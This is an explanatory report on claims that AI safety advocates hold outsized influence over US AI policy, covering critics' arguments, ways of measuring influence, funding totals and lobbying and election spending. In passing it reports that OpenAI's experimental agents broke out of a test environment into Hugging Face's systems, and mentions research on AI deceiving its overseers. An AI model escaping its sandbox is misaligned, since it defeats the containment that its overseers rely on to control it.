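# Do AI safety advocates have outsized influence on AI policy and public debate? The claims and how influence is measured

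## What is claimed, by whom, and what influence means

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press for policies to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many of them are concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, critics on the left, in the technology industry and in the US government have said that this small, well-funded group has more influence over AI policy and public debate than it should. They often call its members "doomers". The critics disagree about what the group has done wrong and whom it serves, and some of their accusations contradict each other.

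### The advocates and their ties

Much of the early funding for AI safety came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement has no leader. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that AI safety became a major focus later, particularly among "longtermists", who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own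 story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI.

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two nonprofits organised the appeals that made extinction a political subject in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, asking for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of the major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety asking governments to make extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

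Those executives' signatures suggest a close overlap between the advocates and the companies. Scribner writes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major safety donor, led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in May 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA proponent, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was a key figure in EA's early days and now distances himself from it, according to eNCA.

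### Extinction as a distraction

The oldest accusation comes from researchers in AI ethics, who study the harms that existing systems do to people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn about the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had been pointing to real and present dangers for years. They asked readers to notice when someone presents science fiction as science. In the Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, they described data centres' water and energy use and wrote that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people AI already affects.

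The extinction statement drew a sharper reply within about a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) compared the warning with a pandemic still under way, a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and climate change. It also argued that if the signatories from industry believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and that if they did not believe it, the urgency was hard to see.

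In June the journal *Nature* made the same complaint in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticized the ideas themselves. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of philosophies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains the reasoning they object to: countless humans may live in the distant future, so MacAskill thinks even a small chance that AI destroys them makes prevention as high a priority as fighting climate change.

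Defenders answered that same summer. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Both had a stake, since Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Price had been its academic director. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, went further and argued that work on present problems could help prevent extinction. Neither reply settles whether crowding out happens. People can hold two worries, but a hearing has a fixed number of witnesses and a front page has a fixed number of stories, so answering the question requires counting how many go to each concern.

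### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Other critics say that a network of donors manufactures fear to obtain regulation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, is the researcher most closely associated with this view. She has spent years mapping what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem. She lists hundreds of groups and traces much of their money, more than $1 billion by her count, to a few donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. She describes the movement as top-down, with no grassroots.

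David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, turned her map into a political slogan. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sacks argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had bought the American public's distrust of AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, objected that the groups' similar language doesn't prove they coordinate, and that the fact that some rich people find a risk serious "isn't an argument against it". Adelstein is right that who funds a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. But money can help spread both true and false warnings, so the question of influence remains open.

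The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to the Trump administration, describes Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as an investor with extensive AI holdings who steered policy to benefit the industry.

The slogan became something close to government policy in September 2026. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its experimental agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Employees of the leading labs then signed an open letter asking for a slowdown, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned in public, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for restraint. Trump responded on 14 September in a series of posts. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with the Russia investigation and climate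 change as hoaxes. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the threat that open-source AI poses to the big labs.

The Pentagon joined in that week with a post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". According to Forlini and Nolan, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a jab at its work on animal welfare.

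By then many people and groups were making the accusation. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, described a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". The Bull Moose Project published totals for that ecosystem's spending, and the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the *New York Post*'s presentation of them deceptive. TWiST Ticker used Sacks's phrase in the headline *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, for news about online campaigns by the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation.

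### Catastrophe as good business

Some critics on the left have a different suspicion about the same warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked why three billionaires would all agree that their own products might be too dangerous. She raised the possibility that the warnings are hype to attract investment, since a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable. She argued that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is "highly convenient" for them because it draws attention away from harms that people can already see. She also noted that the warnings came while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

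Another version of this argument is that strict regulation may give large AI companies an advantage over smaller competitors. The rules cost every company something, but a large firm can pay for lawyers and audits that a start-up or an open-source project cannot afford. Trump raised the same puzzle as Lennard when he asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their companies. Lennard concluded that the warnings served the companies' interests, while Trump called them a hoax to sabotage the country.

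Sacks blames people who want to restrain the AI industry, while Lennard blames the industry itself. If Sacks is right, the rules that advocates want should hurt the companies, and most companies should fight them. If Lennard is right, the companies should welcome the talk of doom and lose little from whatever follows it. The charge of distraction can be true without anyone being to blame, because a sincere scientist with no money could still draw attention away from other subjects.

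Some critics connect the two stories through Anthropic. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that the company's allies back the organisations that issue the warnings. From the other end of politics, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the company "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its stock-market listing would send billions of dollars to the movement. Chen (2026), writing from inside the field in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. That would give them a financial reason not to stop the technology, though they could still want it regulated.

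The claim that safety advocates serve the AI companies' interests cannot hold for the whole industry, because the companies have no single interest. White found that in a 2026 congressional primary in New York, a super PAC backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent millions against Alex Bores, a supporter of tech regulation, while another backed by Anthropic spent millions in his favour. Super PACs are committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Party is not a reliable guide to positions on AI either. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that one AI bill put Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on the same side. Justen discloses that his employer, a journalism centre, gets money from Coefficient Giving.

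### Four things that people call influence

Much of the evidence in this dispute concerns things that resemble influence or might lead to it. Four terms help to sort the evidence.

Resources are the money and staff a group has, whether or not they change anything. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, names Coefficient Giving as its funder. Access is contact with decision-makers, through testimony, meetings or jobs in their offices. An advocate who testifies to a Senate committee has access even if no senator votes differently afterwards. Prominence is how often a group or its ideas appear in news and public debate. For example, more than a hundred million people read Coxon's resignation post within a day, according to Goertzel (2026) in *Jacob Coxon and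 the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*.

A group has influence when a decision, an agenda or a belief changes in a way that it would not have without the group. If a legislator adds a safety audit to a bill after reading an advocate's memo, and would otherwise have left it out, the advocate has had influence, even with little money and no press coverage. A rich group that holds many meetings may still have had no influence.

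An article from October 2026 shows how easily the words are confused with one another. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) claimed that effective altruists had used the summer's events to consolidate "inordinate influence". Wang showed that two nonprofits had helped to organise the lab employees' letter, and traced the nonprofits' people and money to effective altruism through a 2015 online forum account, a 2016 conference talk, past jobs and donations. The article also noted that Anthropic ranks high among the campaign contributors of two members of Congress who introduced AI bills.

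All of this concerns resources and personal ties, and the dates make it harder to infer influence from them. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as a reason. The employees signed their letter on 28 July, so it cannot have prompted the bill. Advocates might still have shaped the bill earlier, since two days is a short time to write legislation. A dated draft with an advocate's edits would be much stronger evidence of that than a campaign contribution.

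Political theorists have distinguished three kinds of influence at least since Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Influence can change a decision, as when a governor signs a bill that she would otherwise have vetoed. It can change an agenda, which is the set of questions that officials and editors treat as worth their time. The ethics researchers' complaint is about agendas, and Price and Connelly observed in 2023 that existential risk was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street. Influence can also change beliefs, as Sacks says the donors have done with the American public. Success in one of these need not carry over to the others, so advocates could get extinction onto the agenda in Washington and still lose the votes on it.

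### What would have happened anyway

The definition of influence involves comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Tax filings document grants and calendar entries document meetings, but nobody can observe a 2026 in which EA donors had spent nothing on AI. Both sides tend not to address this counterfactual problem.

Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". That follows only if Americans who had never encountered the donors' message would feel roughly as Chinese respondents do about AI. The two countries also differ in their press, government, job markets and much else, any of which could produce a gap. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's fears concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors talk about.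 If so, much of the distrust probably has another source.

Advocates' admirers reason in the same way. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in New York, told the reporter for eNCA's story that without "those pioneers" nobody would take AI risk very seriously today. He may be right, but Hinton's warnings and the escape of OpenAI's agents also gave people reasons to worry, and his claim holds only if these would have had little effect on the public without the pioneers' earlier work. The effect of the administration's campaign against EA is also hard to isolate. Forlini and Nolan report that hostility to AI seems to have grown after the attacks on EA began, and cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The attacks may have backfired, or the executives' own warnings that month may have increased the hostility.

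Agreement can also lead to funding or access, rather than result from them. A donor may pick a group because it already holds the donor's views, and an official may invite advocates because she already agrees with them. Funding and access can then coincide with agreement without having changed anyone's mind. Influence that prevents something is even harder to detect, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record.

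Researchers have several imperfect ways to measure influence. In process tracing, they use documents and interviews to reconstruct a decision step by step and find the point at which it changed direction. They can also measure preference attainment, or how close an outcome came to what a group wanted, but this does not show whether the group caused the outcome or was just lucky. Experiments that randomly assign who sees a message can directly test what would have happened without it, but they are far better suited to studying beliefs than acts of Congress.

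### Out of proportion to what

Suppose that someone solved the counterfactual problem and measured the advocates' influence exactly. The figure would still not show whether it was outsized. "Disproportionate" compares two quantities, and it means nothing until the speaker names the second one, the yardstick. Wang's "inordinate" comes without one. The choice matters because a group can look weak beside the industry's lobbyists and strong beside its own small membership, on the same day and on the same evidence. Participants in the dispute have used or implied several yardsticks:

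- the money and staff that AI companies devote to policy
- what the public thinks about AI, and which harms it ranks first
- what AI researchers and other experts believe about the risk
- the attention that present harms receive, such as discrimination or the water use of data centres
- the number of people who belong to the movement or share its views
- the influence of advocates for comparable causes, such as climate change or nuclear disarmament
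- the size of the danger itself, on Price and Connelly's principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it

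## How much money funds AI safety work, and how the totals are made

Critics of AI safety advocates count money more often than any other resource. Their totals range from about $500 million to $43 billion, mostly because they include different causes and years and differ on whether to count promised money as spending.

### Where the figures come from

Some large funders publish their grants in online databases. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grantseekers and grantmakers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026, used Coefficient Giving's database to estimate that the funder gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, in 226 grants. The compiler did not know how much more Coefficient had given in unlisted grants.

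A database also follows the funder's own headings, which can greatly change the total. There are four different figures for Coefficient's funding in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, part of a reference site that uses AI models to check its facts, cites an outside analysis that found $28 million in grants for technical AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* gives about $50 million, from the funder's own progress report, and $63.6 million, from the analyst Stephen McAleese, who used a broader category. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* now reports $168 million for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). The highest figure is six times the lowest, but all four could be right because they may count different kinds of work.

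Estimates for the whole field vary just as much. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving reports for itself. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about twenty times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter. Even so, funding has clearly grown. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million from effective altruists in 2019.

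Tax filings can be used to check what funders announce. Most US charities must file a Form 990, which lists their income, spending and senior salaries. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces that group's filings, organisations with less than $50,000 in revenue need only send a short notice. The forms arrive late, and a single year's figures can mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood Research reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It still spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept its researchers by drawing on earlier grants.

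The newest and largest numbers come from funders' announcements. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $351 million to its AI portfolio in 2025 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. These commitments are promises to pay, often over several years. The 2026 total includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. For other funders, the yearly total has to be estimated. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, posted a running total on its website that rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The *AI safety funder bulletin* doubled that rise to predict $350 million for the year.

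### Weiss-Blatt's three totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's first total for AI safety funding, in 2023, was about $500 million. Another summary of public data put it at $883 million. In a post on X, preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she then pointed out that both totals left out $665 million at the Future of Life Institute. She added that amount to each, getting roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and settled on "over $1 billion", the figure Sacks used.

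One gift therefore accounts for more than half of that total. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the institute a large holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency whose price soon fell. ProPublica shows that the institute received $670.5 million in contributions that year and lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year and $90 million the next. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute got around $500 million from selling the holding, and that Buterin had expected it to get no more than $25 million.

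In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a third total, $2.879 billion, with these parts:

- Coefficient Giving, $2.034 billion
- the Future of Life Institute and its network, $486.2 million
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mostly from Jaan Tallinn's money, $216 million
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, $112.4 million
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, $30 million

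The amount counted for the institute is $179 million smaller than in the earlier total. It is now closer to what the institute has paid out, about $440 million from 2014 through 2024 according to its tax filings, than to what it received. Nearly all of the growth in the total since 2025 must come from Coefficient.

The list also omits Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, so a fuller count could be higher than hers. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Longview had directed $198 million towards reducing AI risk, though some of that may overlap with other funders' grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to fund work on model safety.

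### Taking the latest total apart

The parts appear to include money that funders had planned for 2026 but not yet granted. The $30 million for Schmidt Sciences matches the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists $10 million for 2025 and $20 million expected for 2026. Coefficient's part is also hard to explain without 2026 money. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside count of $336 million for AI safety through 2024. Adding the funder's own figure of $351 million for 2025 gives $687 million, which falls short of Coefficient's part. The table assumes that the total includes all of the funders' planned 2026 money, and removes one kind of money at a time.

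| Money removed | Amount | Total left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $2,879 million |
| Giving planned for 2026 by Coefficient, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt | $1,150 million | $1,729 million |
| The Future of Life Institute's grants to other charities in 2022 | $373 million | $1,356 million |
| 2024 and 2025 grants that Coefficient and Schmidt describe as research, security or fieldbuilding | $529 million | $827 million |

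The first step changes the total most, and it probably goes too far. Coefficient had already committed a good part of its 2026 money by October, so a count of promises made to date would fall between the first two totals. A count of cash in grantees' accounts would be lower.

The second step deals with money that was transferred but not necessarily spent. The Future of Life Institute's expenses jumped to $379 million in 2022, but its *Statements of Financial Position* show that $372.7 million of this went to other charities and only $5.1 million to its own programmes. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future Of Life Foundation*, that foundation, whose officers overlap with the institute's, received about $25 million in 2022 and reported no expenses.

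The same dollar may also be counted twice. The Future of Life Institute began 2024 with net assets of $1.2 million. It reports in *Finances* that it spent $17 million that year, raised $85,000 from individual and new donors, and covered the difference from its endowment. Yet its tax filing shows $21.1 million in contributions. Both can be true if a related body now holds the endowment and pays the institute from it. In that case, a dollar that left the institute in 2022, returned in 2024 and was then spent would count as an expense twice. Some of the $373 million may have gone directly to independent charities that used it, so deducting all of it is the largest correction the accounts could justify. The smallest is the foundation's idle $25 million, if that money came from the institute.

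The last step is the least certain. Coefficient does not list policy work in its heading, but fieldbuilding includes training for people who later go into government. The $827 million at the bottom still includes technical research from before 2024, research grants from Tallinn's fund, and the institute's academic grants, so it is only a rough ceiling on past spending for policy and persuasion. It is 29% of the sum Weiss-Blatt published.

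Some of this money is easier to classify as advocacy or research. From 2022 through 2024, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns openly, spent about $21 million on everything other than grants, including its offices. In 2024, 11% of its budget went to media and outreach. In 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment. Research funding comes to more than $300 million when this is added to the grants to Redwood and Epoch and $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into the field. Epoch states in *Support us* that it does not lobby or advocate policies. Research can still shape policy, since officials read it, but a critic who calls all of it propaganda has to show how it persuades anyone.

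### The $43 billion figure

*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, gives much larger sums. It reports that effective altruist donors and people behind Anthropic have "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion.

The first sum includes $3.9 billion in Coefficient grants, roughly everything Coefficient had given to any cause when the report came out. AI safety received about 12% of the first $2.8 billion, by the count that Longterm Wiki cites, and still less than a fifth of the $3.9 billion once the 2025 grants are added. Much of the rest went to global health and farm animals. Coefficient also supports GiveWell, which directs donations to cost-effective health programmes and has nothing to do with AI. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a pledge that increased this support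 in July 2026. The Bull Moose Project also counts LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings among the donors, and its sum includes political donations. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti described the whole sum, including grants for health work such as malaria nets, as support for Democrats and left-wing causes.

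The $37.8 billion is a projection. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in early 2026 by Transformer, an outlet whose main funder is Coefficient, gives the same number and shows the calculation. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Forbes* estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion. Eighty percent of each stake is about $5.4 billion, and seven times that is $37.8 billion.

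The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge depends on the company's value. The pledge isn't legally binding, and the founders have named no recipients. AI wealth already goes to other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that donors tied to the industry had given roughly $40 million to farm animal welfare so far that year. Much of the founders' money may well reach AI safety groups one day, but it can't have affected laws passed or polls taken before they gave it.

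The Bull Moose Project, which made this count, has allies in the dispute. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that it shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. These ties show the group's political affiliation, but not who paid for its report. Another critical article, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, gives a 2025 total of $1.25 billion for six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism. That figure also appears to cover all causes, not just AI safety, because Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put Coefficient's giving alone at over $1 billion for the year.

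AI's share of Coefficient's giving has nonetheless grown, from about 12% through 2024 to around a third in 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, which would put AI's share at about half. Some critics already treat Coefficient as mainly an AI funder, which has not been true but may soon be.

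### One dominant funder

Critics and funders agree that the money is concentrated. These are the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s estimates for the six largest funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
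| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient gave about three quarters of this money in 2025 and would give somewhat more than half in 2026. These shares include some double counting, because some funders give money to other funders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's share of all tracked funding since 2017 at 30% to 40%. Coefficient is the biggest donor by all of these measures, though other funders' giving is growing faster.

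In October 2025 Coefficient wrote that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, provided a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It also gave a political reason for seeking other donors. Policy groups, it said, do better with funders who fit their setting, and Good Ventures passes over some opportunities, which can include conservative groups that might do useful work on AI. Other donors have begun to contribute. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million from people other than herself and Moskovitz, across all its causes.

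Concentrated funding makes grantees dependent on their main funder. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Coefficient. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety project that Coefficient turned down, said the field has "effectively one big funder". A Coefficient grantmaker confirmed part of this in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writing that groups try to diversify but find other money scarcer. Such a funder can influence applicants without giving orders, because they can guess what it likes. The grant records fit that explanation, but they would also fit if Coefficient simply picked good groups and other donors stayed away.

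### Donors with stakes in Anthropic

Several of these donors have also invested in Anthropic, which the groups they fund study and sometimes criticise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz, like Tallinn, was an early investor. Tallinn also sits on the Future of Life Institute's board. The EA Forum page *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Anthropic's first two large funding rounds among that nonprofit's investments. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, worth $580 million, while his FTX Future Fund was pledging $160 million to causes that included AI safety research, according to Fortune (2022). FTX collapsed in November 2022.

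Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic make up 82% of Weiss-Blatt's latest total, so most of the money she counts comes through funders that have invested in Anthropic or whose main donors have. The OpenAI Foundation is tied even more closely to OpenAI than these funders are to Anthropic.

Longterm Wiki reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved $500 million of Anthropic stock into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. This changes their incentive, because they can no longer profit personally from those shares, but they still have more money for grants if Anthropic does well.

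Critics disagree about the effects of such ties. Super PACs backed by Meta and OpenAI say that advocates want rules that would favour Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. If she is right, the money weakens the advocates who would stop AI development altogether. One rejection is weak evidence, however, because Coefficient turns down many groups for other reasons.

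The clearest test so far is SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices and has Tallinn as its main funder. It ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times. The anonymously written *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found SaferAI's criticism substantive but objected that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. It also found no evidence that Holden Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants.

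Some recipients do have rules about donors. METR, which tests advanced models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch does accept money from large labs. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from big technology companies and from developers of general AI. It says that no donor except Tallinn, as a board member, influences its positions, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. Buterin has distanced himself from the institute because it moved from a wide range of existential risks towards political advocacy on AI, which supports its claim that he does not direct it.

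Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also said philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but might never win a majority. His reply is a better defense against the charge of self-interest than against the charge of disproportionate influence, since he concedes that donors may press for things most people have not asked for.

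### What the money can and cannot show

Funding records are good evidence of capacity, because without the donors there would be fewer safety researchers and policy staff. Berger said that organisations that investigate dangerous AI behaviour, such as Redwood, "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but the grants support his claim, and few buyers would pay a laboratory to study how AI systems might deceive their overseers.

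These figures do not show what all these people changed. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly overview by Campos and Schiff, lists a lack of feedback loops among the sector's problems. Funders cannot readily tell which grants work, and neither can critics who add up the same grants. Money can also go unspent. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient, warned in May 2026 that for every grantmaker Coefficient failed to hire, millions of dollars would usually stay in an account for another year.

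The order of events also limits the argument. The risk of extinction reached the political agenda in the spring of 2023, when AI safety funding was a small fraction of its present level. Sacks blamed donors for public distrust in November 2025, before Coefficient made the 2026 grants that account for much of Weiss-Blatt's latest total. If funding caused those changes, it did so with much smaller sums, and an advocate could have had the same success with a tenth of today's budget.

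## Lobbying and election spending on both sides

Companies and advocates file the same forms when they lobby Congress or spend money on federal elections, so these records allow comparisons that grant databases do not. Large technology companies and their trade associations were on course to spend more than $80 million on federal lobbying in 2026, and the published counts include no spending on that scale by safety groups. In the midterm elections, however, super PACs that favour AI regulation outspent those that oppose it. Much of the pro-regulation super PACs' money came from Anthropic, an AI company.

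### What the law makes public

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report every three months how much they spent on lobbying, which subjects and bills they raised, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They need not name the officials they met, state what they asked for or divide the spending between subjects. Meta's total therefore includes lobbying on children's online safety and many other subjects as well as AI. Consultants who plan a campaign but don't meet officials themselves can usually avoid registering.

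Super PACs must regularly report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. They must also report large independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign, within 24 or 48 hours. Digital Freedom Fund's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $2.97 million of direct mail about Ohio's Senate race, with the date, the candidates and the address of the consulting firm that received the money. The treasurer signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the committee did not consult any candidate.

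However, the named donor may be a nonprofit, which can usually keep its own donors secret. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* finding that at least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit only weeks old. Both sides of the AI dispute use nonprofits in their campaigns. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, describes Build American AI as the "dark-money arm" of Leading the Future, the main industry-backed network. It also reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the main safety network, received $30 million from undisclosed sources in addition to Anthropic's money.

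Payments can be as hard to trace as donations. Sledge (2026) analysed FEC records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

Even complete reports arrive after a delay. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that super PACs' post-election report, due to the FEC on 3 December, covers 15 October to 23 November. The published totals for AI groups come from earlier filings, so they may miss some late donors and corrections.

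### Federal lobbying

Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the power of money in politics, compiled companies' lobbying filings in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Eleven technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying from January to June 2026, about 10% more than in the same months of 2025. The second-quarter figures follow.

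| Organisation | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | almost $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| ByteDance and TikTok's US venture | $1.88 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| TechNet (trade association) | $440,000 |
| Snap | $240,000 |
| X | $190,000 |
| NetChoice (trade association) | $60,000 |

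Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 324 lobbyists that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Meta spent another $5.9 million from July to September, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

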